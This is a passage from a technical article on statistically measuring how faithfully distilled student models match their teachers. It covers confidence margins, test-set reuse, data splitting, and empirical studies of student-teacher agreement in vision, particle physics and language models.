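Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for any score between 0 and 1, such as a 1 for each disagreement and a 0 for each match. Let $\hat r$ be the average on $n$ independent contexts and $r$ the true average. For a student fixed in advance, the inequality is, in the form that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use:

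$$P(|\hat r - r| \ge \tau) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\tau = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 1.36 percentage points for 10,000 contexts. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 4 percent of them, the true disagreement rate lies between 2.64 and 5.36 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The inequality must hold for every possible disagreement rate, so its bound is loose when disagreements are rare. After a perfect score, it still allows a rate of 1.36 percent, about 45 times the exact limit. Exact intervals use the observed rate. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that with 10,000 test images, these intervals extend at most about one percentage point either way.

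### Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints

When a developer scores $k$ students on the same $n$ contexts, the probability that at least one score is off by $\tau$ or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2ke^{-2\tau^2 n}$. This is the union bound. With 10,000 contexts, going from one checkpoint to 50 widens the margin from 1.36 to 1.95 points. The wider margin covers all 50 checkpoints at once, so it covers whichever one the developer keeps. The margin grows slowly with more candidates, to 2.30 points for a thousand and 2.96 for a million.

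Suppose 50 students each have a true disagreement rate of 5 percent and make independent mistakes. On 10,000 contexts, their measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, and the lowest of the 50 is about 4.5 percent on average. On 1,000 contexts, the lowest is about 3.5 percent. In both cases the best-scoring student leads only by luck, because all 50 have the same true rate. Checkpoints from a single training run share most of their mistakes, so luck usually gives the best one a smaller lead.

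A separate test set avoids this error. Its contexts are not used to choose the student, so the margin for a single student fixed in advance, 1.36 points, applies again.

The 1.95-point margin holds only if the 50 candidates don't depend on the validation contexts. Checkpoints saved at regular intervals in one run meet this condition, because measuring the validation loss doesn't change the weights. Early stopping only determines when training ends, so the bound still holds if $k$ counts every checkpoint that training could have reached. But if a developer changes the temperature in response to the scores and trains again, the new students depend on the validation set, and the calculation doesn't apply to them.

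### KL divergence has no largest value

Hoeffding's inequality requires scores with a known range, so it applies to top-1 disagreement but not to KL divergence, which has no upper limit. If a student gave "cat" a probability of one in a million on the blurred photograph and split the rest 0.9 to 0.1 between dog and fox, its KL divergence from the teacher would be about 9. At one in a trillion it would be about 19, and smaller probabilities would raise it further.

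Suppose a student matches its teacher perfectly except on one kind of context, which occurs once in 100,000 uses. About 90 percent of test sets with 10,000 contexts will contain no such context, so the average divergence measured on them will be exactly zero. The true average is the divergence on that kind of context divided by 100,000. Since that divergence can be arbitrarily large, the true average can exceed any margin of error around the measured zero.

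The developer can restore the bound by clipping the divergences, which means picking a cap, say 10, and replacing every larger value with the cap. The margin is then ten times that of a score between 0 and 1, or 0.136 for 10,000 contexts, which is wide for a student whose average divergence is 0.05. A lower cap narrows the margin but clips more of the large divergences, and whatever the cap, the bound covers only the clipped average.

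Another way to bound the divergence is to mix a small amount of the uniform distribution into the student's output distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a one percent mix, every token has a probability of at least one in ten million, and the divergence at one position cannot exceed 16.1. This bound applies to the mixed student, so the developer has to deploy that version.

### The unit of splitting

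All these margins are valid only if the contexts are independent. Tokens from the same answer are not independent, and neither are frames from the same robot episode. If a developer shuffles them and splits them at random into training and test sets, the training set will include contexts very similar to the test contexts, which makes the score too good. The test set will also hold less information than its size suggests, which makes the margin too narrow.

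*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example of correlated data. It describes AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose value network predicts from a board position who will win. Silver and colleagues first trained this network on complete games between people. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome, so the network could lower its training error by memorising how each game ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and at best 0.37 on the test set.

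They then generated over 30 million new games in which AlphaGo's own networks played both sides, and took one position from each. To vary the positions, they had one network play up to a random point, inserted a random legal move, and let a stronger network finish. Each training example was the position after the random move, labelled with the game's final result. After training on these examples, the error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. This test error and the earlier one may come from different kinds of game, so the better evidence is the gap between training and test error, which shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

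The first test set could expose the memorisation only if most of its games were new to the network. The human data held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games, about 184 per game. For the companion network that picks moves, Silver and colleagues used the first million positions as the test set. If they split the data the same way for the value network, and the file kept each game together, at most one game was in both the training and test sets. If they had instead drawn the million test positions at random, each would have had about 177 positions from its own game in the training set. The memorising network would then probably have scored much closer to 0.19, and the memorisation would have gone unnoticed.

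Developers can make the same mistake with language-model data. If they hold out random tokens, those tokens are still part of the student's context when it trains on later positions in the same answers. Splitting by answer is not enough when the teacher wrote several answers to each prompt. If the teacher wrote four answers to each of 10,000 prompts and the developer holds out a random tenth of the 40,000 answers, about 99.9 percent of the held-out answers will have at least one other answer to the same prompt in the training set. The score then measures how well the student predicts another answer to a prompt it has trained on. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole prompts to the training, validation or test set before running the teacher, and in robotics by assigning whole episodes.

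Near-duplicates, such as two copies of a forum question or an exercise with the numbers changed, are harder to handle because nobody has labelled them as belonging together. Matches between training and test data make the score misleading when they come from how the developer collected the data and will not recur in use. But if a third of the prompts in use repeat earlier ones, a random test set in which a third of the prompts repeat training prompts gives the right average.

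Duplicates can also enter before distillation begins, since most language-model students start from a pretrained model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some pretrained base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Across 20 benchmarks, giving these examples no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. A fidelity score may be misleading for the same reason, because teacher and student may agree on a public question when both have memorised its answer. Removing duplicates does not correct for overtraining on the tested task, which *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes from this kind of contamination. An overtrained model has practised the type of question so heavily that its score overstates its general ability.

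Even a test set without leaks can be smaller than it looks. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. Take 10,000 token comparisons from 50 prompts, 200 from each. With a correlation of only 0.1 the design effect is 20.9, so the comparisons are worth about 480 independent ones and the margin is 4.6 times as wide. With perfect correlation they are worth 50, and a perfect score leaves room for a disagreement rate of about 6 percent.

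The usual correction treats each prompt as one unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups to estimate uncertainty. Both methods need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum, because with fewer the methods underestimate the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on the normal approximation fail on small sets of clustered questions even after this correction.

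### Using one test set many times

A test set stops being fresh once its results influence what the developer does next. Statisticians call such reuse adaptive. Dwork and colleagues count both hyperparameter tuning and checking a stopping condition as adaptive reuse, so early stopping makes the validation set less fresh.

They showed how far a held-out score can exceed true accuracy, using data that contain nothing to learn. Each of 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new examples. Half the examples formed the training set and half the held-out set. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both halves and had the same sign, then built a classifier from the votes of 500 of them. It scored over 63 percent on both halves. Hoeffding's margin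 for a classifier fixed in advance would have been 1.36 points.

The error comes from many small chance effects adding up. On the held-out half, each selected attribute leans towards the correct label by about 0.015 standard deviations, only because the analyst picked it for doing so. Summing 500 attributes multiplies the lean by 500 but the random spread by only about 22, the square root of 500. The vote therefore leans the right way by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to be right 63 percent of the time on the held-out examples.

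For $k$ models chosen without looking at a test set of $n$ examples, the error generally grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a simple adaptive strategy that can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. The guarantee becomes uninformative once the number of adaptive uses reaches $n$, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also notes.

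Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, an algorithm that the analyst uses to check results against the held-out set without seeing the set directly. For each quantity the analyst checks, it compares the averages on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they were close. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The number of checks the analyst can make is exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided that only a limited number of them turn out to be overfitted. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the attributes did carry information, the analyst could still use it to find a good classifier. These experiments used looser settings than the proof requires.

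Ordinary reuse of test sets has done much less harm than the reuse in the coin-flip experiment. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been reusing for about a decade, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The latest models lost less than older ones, the opposite of what would be expected if overuse of the old test sets had caused the drop, since the latest models had benefited from the most tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while an older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

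Sampling error could not explain drops of this size either. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by including only the easiest candidate images. So careful researchers who followed the same written procedure still produced a different distribution, and a bound computed on the old test set does not apply to the new one.

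Kaggle's machine learning competitions offer a larger sample. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set throughout a competition, and a second part decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting, typically under one point of accuracy even among the best entries. The exceptions mostly had faulty or tiny test sets, so how the organisers built the test set mattered more than thousands of submissions. In one competition, the two parts were not independent random samples. In another, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people, and a third had a public test set of 90 examples.

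Mania and colleagues attribute part of this resilience to the similarity of the models. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar models get lucky on the same images, so testing another one adds little risk of overfitting the test set. Even without allowing for similarity, a test set of 50,000 images is enough to estimate the accuracy of about 257,000 models of typical accuracy to within one percentage point, provided nobody used earlier test results to choose them. Allowing for similarity makes that number about four times larger. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting a test set also gets harder as the number of classes grows. That should help with language models,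 which choose among many thousands of tokens.

The most direct measurement of the advantage of tuning on the test set comes from Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each repeat they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings, picked the best once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and compared the test accuracy of the two picks. On CIFAR-10 the two picks tied in 48 percent of repeats, nearly always because they were the same settings. Tuning on the test set gave a statistically detectable advantage on every benchmark, on some after only three settings. But the advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeats in 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in the main comparison, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

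Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report test-set tuning openly and treat it as fairly benign. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but less so for judging one student's fidelity. They compare the inflation from tuning with variation that comes partly from new data splits and new random starting weights, and a developer with a finished student won't redraw either. The developer needs to know how far this student's score is from its true rate, and an inflation of half a percentage point is serious if the claimed disagreement is one percent. The same statistics apply to agreement with a teacher, but the reassuring figures in these studies come from people tuning for accuracy.

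### Fresh labels and the teacher's training data

A developer with a teacher can make a fresh test set more easily than most benchmark builders can, by drawing new contexts and running the teacher on them once. A new ImageNet test set, by contrast, took months of collecting and human labelling. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises keeping several test sets and using each one as a validation set after it has been used for testing, which is practical when labels are cheap. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues) describes a formal mechanism that charges for every query and spends the money on new samples, so that the answers stay valid however the analyst chooses the queries. In distillation, the money would mainly pay for running the teacher.

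Test contexts have to be new to both the teacher and the student, even when contexts are scarce. Ba and Caruana worried, when working with speech recordings, that an overfitted teacher behaves differently on its own training data, and the same concern applies to testing. For example, a teacher might give "cat" a memorised probability of 0.99 on one of its training photographs but 0.70 on a similar new one. If a student closely matched the teacher on the first photograph, the developer would learn little about how well it matches on the second.

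In training, the difference can do lasting harm, as Dao, Kamath and colleagues proved in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021). They constructed a problem in which the student's error stays above a fixed level however many examples it gets, because it sees only the overfitted teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own training data. Their remedy is cross-fitting:

1. Divide the data into equal parts, or folds.
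2. For each fold, train a teacher on all the other folds, and use it to label the contexts in the fold it has not seen.
3. Train one student on all the folds together, using these labels.

With cross-fitting, every label comes from a teacher that did not train on that context, and the student can still use the whole dataset. In the constructed problem, the cross-fitted student's error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. More generally, the error bound for ordinary distillation grows with the complexity of the teacher's model class, which may be very large. Cross-fitting makes that part of the bound depend on the student's class instead, although errors in the teachers' probabilities still add to the bound. The theorem requires differences in loss to be bounded, much as Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded variables.

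In experiments with random forests (collections of decision trees) on the FICO dataset, cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to 4 points. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues made the teachers overfit by switching off the random flipping and cropping of images. Cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers. Combined with a second correction, which uses the original labels to offset errors in the teacher's probabilities, it raised the student's accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

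This work uses the teacher only to estimate the true probability of each class, so cross-fitting is of limited use for copying a teacher faithfully. With five folds, the student learns from five teachers, each trained on four-fifths of the data, and none of them is the model the developer set out to copy. Cross-fitting also requires training the teacher several times, which is very expensive for a large language model and impossible for someone who can only query a finished one. To copy one particular model faithfully, it is better to leave that model as it is and collect contexts it never trained on.

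## Whether students that score well match their teachers

The argument also assumes that the score measures agreement with the teacher, but developers often choose checkpoints and report results by comparing the student's answers with the correct ones. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into five small networks for a particle-physics task, and in every run kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss against the correct labels. This makes sense if the goal is an accurate classifier, but such a score can improve while the student moves away from its teacher. Researchers who measured fidelity directly have often found it lower than the student's accuracy would suggest.

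### Digits and photographs

The founding study, by Stanton and colleagues, began with an easy case. They distilled LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, into another network of the same design. The teacher was trained on only 200 MNIST images and classified 84 to 86 percent of the test images correctly. Had it been trained on the full set, it would have exceeded 99 percent, and any equally accurate student would have agreed with it on almost every image. The students trained on the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, teacher and student agreed on over 99 percent of the test set. Since the teacher misread about one digit in seven, the student had copied its mistakes too.

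The same approach worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, and distilling between networks with the same architecture is called self-distillation. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the training set with up to 50,000 synthetic images. As they added images, the student's agreement with its teacher on the test set rose but stayed below 80 percent, and its accuracy fell. The student was more accurate than its teacher when trained on few distillation images but lost this advantage with more, so a developer who chose the most accurate student would have picked the one that agreed least with its teacher.

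A further experiment used an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher and compared many ways of altering the training images. Blending pairs of images, at a temperature of 4, gave the best agreement between student and teacher, about 86 percent. Ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature gave 84.5 percent. Other methods gave the best accuracy.

Even 86 percent overstates how much the student learned from this particular teacher. In the control described earlier, students of an independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did. Much of the agreement therefore came from general competence at the task.

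The pattern also held for a larger image collection and for text, where the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative:

| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
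| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |

Larger ensembles were easier to imitate, perhaps because averaging many networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes.

### Too little data or too little fitting

In self-distillation, the student is large enough to match its teacher exactly, since it could have the same weights. In the ensemble experiments, doubling the student's depth added only 2 to 3 points of agreement. Stanton and colleagues therefore tested two explanations for the disagreement other than student size.

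One possible explanation for the gap between student and teacher was that many different students could fit the distillation data equally well yet behave differently from the teacher on other inputs. The teacher had also trained on the same images, where its outputs may be unrepresentative. To test whether reusing those images mattered, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained the teacher on the first half. One student then learned from the teacher's outputs on that half, another from its outputs on the unseen half, and a third from both. The student trained on the unseen half matched the teacher more closely than the one trained on the first half, as expected, but was less accurate. The best agreement was still only about 85 percent, so reusing the teacher's training data explained little of the gap.

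The other explanation was that training failed to find a good match even on the distillation data. With 50,000 synthetic images added, the self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on 95 percent of the images it trained on. Agreement fell to between 80 and 90 percent when the images were heavily altered, and to 60 percent when several alterations were combined. Yet the combined alterations led to better agreement on the test set than some milder ones that the student had fitted more closely. More varied images give the student more information about the teacher, but they also make the teacher's outputs harder to fit.

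To study the fitting problem by itself, Stanton and colleagues distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into a copy of itself using only crops and flips. They replaced the batch normalisation layers because their running statistics can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. The student agreed with its teacher on 78.95 percent of the training data after 300 epochs and 83.3 percent after 5,000. The longer runs also left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the extra training may not account for the whole rise. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, made agreement worse.

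They then moved the student's starting point towards a known solution. If $\theta_t$ stands for the teacher's final weights and $\theta_r$ for random ones, the student started from

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor match. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100 percent. So a perfect match exists, but ordinary training from random weights does not reach it. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. Agreement on the test set was 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent from a random start. Starting near the teacher's final weights is not a practical remedy, because a developer who has those weights and can run a network of that size could copy them.

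### A failure that early stopping does not address

Early stopping guards against a student that fits its training sample too closely, but the ResNet-20 student did not fit its sample closely enough. It agreed with its teacher on about 79 percent of the training data and, in the experiment with different starting weights, on about 77 percent of the test images. Early stopping might narrow the gap of about 2 points between these figures, which is small compared with the student's shortfall of more than 20 points from perfect agreement.

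A student that matches its teacher poorly can still have a healthy-looking validation curve, with a loss that falls, levels off and never rises. The developer has to check the level of the fidelity score as well as its trend, and measure agreement with the teacher on both training and held-out data. If agreement is low on both, the student is underfitting and needs better or longer training, or possibly a different size. If agreement is high on the training data but low on held-out contexts, training on more varied contexts would help more. Stopping earlier would help with neither problem unless the validation loss against the teacher had begun to rise.

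### When students do follow their own teacher

Later work has partly revised this picture. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical students on the same images, one on correct labels and the other on a teacher's probabilities, and varied how much of the teacher's dataset the students received. On CIFAR-100, distillation helped most when data were scarce:

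| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with correct labels | Gain from distillation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 2.1 |

The last row shows the usual self-distillation gain, which is small but real. Across dataset sizes, the students that gained most in accuracy also gained most in agreement with the teacher, although none reached 100 percent agreement. Lanzillotta and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit accompanies alignment with the teacher, and that perfect alignment is unnecessary.

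Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. Suppose the teacher is right 74.4 percent of the time, like the network trained on all the labels. A student that is right 35.4 percent of the time can agree with it on at most 61 percent of images, while one that is right 60.9 percent of the time can agree on up to 86.5 percent. So a large gain in accuracy allows a large gain in agreement, even if the student has learned nothing peculiar to its teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared their students with label-trained ones. A comparison with students of an independent teacher would better separate the agreement that comes from accuracy from the agreement that comes from learning the teacher's peculiarities.

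The particle-physics study has better evidence of specific imitation. Its networks decide whether a jet, a spray of particles in a detector, came from a top quark or was ordinary background. Distillation lowered the student's KL divergence from its teacher in all 30 combinations of teacher and student, by more than half on average, compared with training the same student without a teacher. The distilled students also repeated more of their teachers' false alarms. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to mistake it for a top-quark jet if its own teacher had, which general competence would not explain. The smallest network, with about 1,200 parameters, came no closer to its teacher.

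These students trained on 1.2 million jets and had to match only one probability per jet, which probably made imitation easier than on CIFAR-100. They also learned partly from the correct labels, with a weight of 0.3.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared performance with teacher agreement in language-model students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two was negative on all six sets of mathematics problems, but statistically significant on only two, at −0.63 and −0.37. Performance was also nearly unrelated to how closely the wording of the student's reasoning resembled the teacher's. The correlations pool students of different sizes, which could hide a relation among students of one size. Still, they give a developer no grounds for relying on a student's benchmark score instead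 of measuring its fidelity.

### When closer imitation undoes task progress

In some cases the student cannot come closer to its teacher without giving up part of what it has learned about the task. Yuan and Tao (2026), in *Learning Beyond Full Imitation*, proved exactly when this happens for a single context. Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities, $q$ the student's and $y$ the correct class. The student's margin over a wrong class $j$ is $M_j = \log(q_y/q_j)$. Suppose the student changes its probabilities to $q'$, and the margins change by $\Delta M_j$. Then

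$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q') + \sum_{j\neq y}(p_j - q_j)\,\Delta M_j$$

The conflict arises only when the student gives every wrong class no more probability than the teacher does. Each $p_j - q_j$ is then zero or positive. As long as no margin shrinks, the right-hand side cannot be negative, and any change increases the student's divergence from the teacher. If the student gives some wrong class more probability than the teacher does, slightly lowering that class's score brings the student closer to the teacher without shrinking any margin.

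In their worked example, the first of three classes is correct. The teacher's probabilities are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the student's are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the student's divergence from the teacher is 0.85. The student's loss on the correct label is 0.11, while a perfect imitator's would be 0.92, so a developer who selects checkpoints by this loss would prefer the unfaithful student. The student can still learn how the teacher ranks the two wrong classes. If its probabilities move to about 0.946, 0.023 and 0.032, it matches the teacher's ratio of 5 to 7 between them without shrinking the correct class's margin over either, but its divergence rises to 1.10.

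The theorem shows that imitation conflicts with "task progress" only in the narrow sense of larger margins, and a student can lose some margin without losing accuracy. The teacher in the example also puts the correct class first, so a perfect imitator would answer correctly, but with less confidence.

The condition is common in practice. Yuan and Tao trained a student on CIFAR-100 using only correct labels and compared it with a stronger network on 2,000 images, each shown in eight versions. The student met the condition in 50.00 percent of cases after 20 epochs and 58.90 percent after 60. Their training method, which keeps the margins and teaches only the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes, was 0.47 points more accurate than standard distillation on CIFAR-100 without needing to produce a faithful copy. The correct labels can also make a student imitate its teacher less closely over a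 whole training run. In Cho and Hariharan's experiment, dropping the distillation loss partway through improved accuracy but worsened imitation.

Closer imitation can also fail to improve the student's performance on the task. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes the case where the teacher doesn't capture part of the problem's structure. The student keeps getting closer to the teacher, but its error on the task stops falling because it is learning the teacher's omissions.

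### Variety in generated answers

A language model can give many different answers to one prompt, and a faithful student should give each one about as often as its teacher does. A developer who compares only the most probable answers would miss a difference in variety. Cui and Pei (2026) studied this in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, using biomedical questions, a GPT-2 teacher and smaller DistilGPT2 students. The students trained on one sampled answer per question, and their answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's.

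Cui and Pei attribute this to collapsing the teacher's distribution into a single answer. With a limited set of prompts, a student can fit the one answer it saw for each and lose the alternatives. The evidence is mixed. In another of their experiments, 20 students shared the same starting weights and teacher answers, and the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

Training on five answers per question instead of one raised the correlation between the teacher's variability and the student's from 0.07 to 0.14, and to 0.15 when the researchers also weighted teacher and student estimates by their variances. However, direct fine-tuning, included for comparison, also gave 0.15. Distilling from several answers therefore reversed some of the damage done by distilling from one, but there was little sign that it passed on the teacher's particular pattern of uncertainty.

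### Better answers with worse reasoning

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's worked solutions to questions from a United States medical licensing exam, and audited the student's reasoning step by step. On 1,273 test questions, the accuracy of the student's most probable answer rose from 72.9 to 76.3 percent, and the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 sampled answers rose from 74.7 to 84.4 percent. The student's confidence also became better calibrated, so the student improved on every usual measure.

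Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged each reasoning step in isolation as correct, wrong or uncertain, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency. Among the steps not marked uncertain, the student's share of wrong steps rose from 30.6 percent before distillation to 50.3 percent after, compared with 17.3 percent for the teacher. The share rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent even on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both times, so discarding traces with wrong answers would not solve the problem.

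The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the direction was the same with other judges and when the judge could not see the correct answer. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them also found errors in 40.7 percent of the distilled student's steps, compared with 27.4 percent of the original student's and 2.4 percent of the teacher's.

The answers could improve because choosing among a few options is much easier than writing a correct explanation. On 196 questions, the correct option was the second most common among the original student's 64 answers, and distillation made it the most common on 123 of them. This required only a modest shift in votes, and the individual medical claims in the reasoning did not have to be right.

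The audit counts only factual errors, so the student's wording may well have become more like the teacher's. But the student became less like the teacher in factual reliability, as its share of wrong steps was 13 points above the teacher's before distillation and 33 points above it afterwards.

The split does not appear in every case. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, accuracy rose and step errors fell slightly. On the medical questions, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a weaker student, rose from 48.6 to 67.6 percent, and its share of wrong steps fell from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student is capable enough to imitate an expert's manner without the expert's knowledge.

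### Is infidelity useful?

Some infidelity is welcome, since a student that matched its teacher perfectly could never beat it. In the particle-physics study, every student of the weakest teacher became more accurate than that teacher. But students usually disagree with their teachers far more than the improvement requires.

The IMDB result shows this. With a single network as teacher, the student was 1.0 point more accurate and disagreed with the teacher on 13.5 percent of the reviews. There are only two classes, so one of the two models is right in each disagreement. The student must have corrected the teacher on about 7.3 percent of the reviews and made new mistakes on about 6.3 percent. The 1-point gain required disagreement on only 1 percent of the reviews. In the remaining disagreements, about 12.5 percent of the reviews, corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

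A student that replaces some of its teacher's mistakes with new ones may be acceptable to a developer who needs only correct answers, but not to people who have already tested the teacher and want to rely on those tests. For instance, an engineer may have built safeguards around the teacher's known mistakes, and these would not cover the student's new ones. Such a student is also unsuitable for someone who wants to study the teacher through a copy, because the copy's peculiarities may be its own.

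A good score is weakest as evidence of a match when the student has to inherit a property that accuracy doesn't measure. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, lists such properties for different uses. A medical or legal assistant should keep the teacher's sense of when to decline or refer a question, and a system that answers from documents should keep the teacher's choice of evidence. Wang accepts that some teacher behaviours are not worth preserving, and asks developers to state which losses they have measured and why they accept them.

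One measured benefit of fidelity is better calibration. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trained students to detect invented facts by predicting how much a language model's answers to a prompt would vary. Detection was poor where the student failed to learn the teacher's pattern of uncertainty.

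Truthfulness and ethical judgement can also change with little effect on the usual scores. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted distilled GPT-2 models after training to favour better answers on tests of both. Ethical judgement scores improved by 5 to 9 percent and truthfulness scores by 2 to 5 percent, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by at most 1.6 percent. If a developer can change these properties with so little effect on perplexity, a good perplexity score is weak evidence that the student inherited them.

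### Which fidelity measures to use

For a classifier, the average KL divergence from teacher to student on validation contexts is the best basis for choosing a checkpoint, because it accounts for every class. Top-1 agreement is easier to interpret, so it is useful in the final report, alongside the original teacher's agreement with a student distilled from an independent teacher. If the two agreement scores are 86 and 84 percent, only the 2-point difference is evidence of specific imitation. If training a second teacher would take too much compute, a lighter check is to count how often the student gives the same wrong answer in contexts where the teacher is wrong, and compare that with a student trained on correct labels.

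For generated text, the KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers $y$ that the teacher writes to a prompt $x$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Small divergences per token add up. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total divergence of 10, so the student typically gives the teacher's answer about 22,000 times less probability than the teacher does. Developers should therefore report the total for a typical answer as well as the average per token. The calculation requires the teacher's probabilities and covers only text that the teacher wrote.

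Without those probabilities, a developer can compare samples. Ramesh and colleagues measured how similar the reasoning was using BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97, so using both adds little. Both can miss an error that changes one word, such as "raises" for "lowers" in a sentence about blood pressure.

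Similarity scores also need a baseline, because two answers from the teacher to the same prompt will differ. If pairs of teacher answers have an average similarity of 0.80, a student whose answers score 0.79 against the teacher's is almost as similar to the teacher as the teacher is to itself. The same 0.79 would be poor if the teacher's pairs scored 0.95. Cui and Pei sampled 20 answers per model and compared the answers' average embedding and their spread. This also detects a student that gives the teacher's typical answer without its variety.

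None of these scores would have exposed the errors in the medical reasoning, since a false step can look much like a true one. If readers will rely on the reasoning, the developer should check a sample of steps from both teacher and student for errors, have an expert review some of them, and compare the two error rates. The same method works for refusals, citations and other behaviours the student must inherit.

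## When the student acts on its own outputs

For robots and language models, a standard held-out score measures the student's outputs one at a time, in contexts taken from the teacher's rollouts. In use, the student continues from its own earlier outputs, including its mistakes. The argument for faithful imitation assumes that agreement on single outputs carries over to the student's own rollouts.

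### How small disagreements add up

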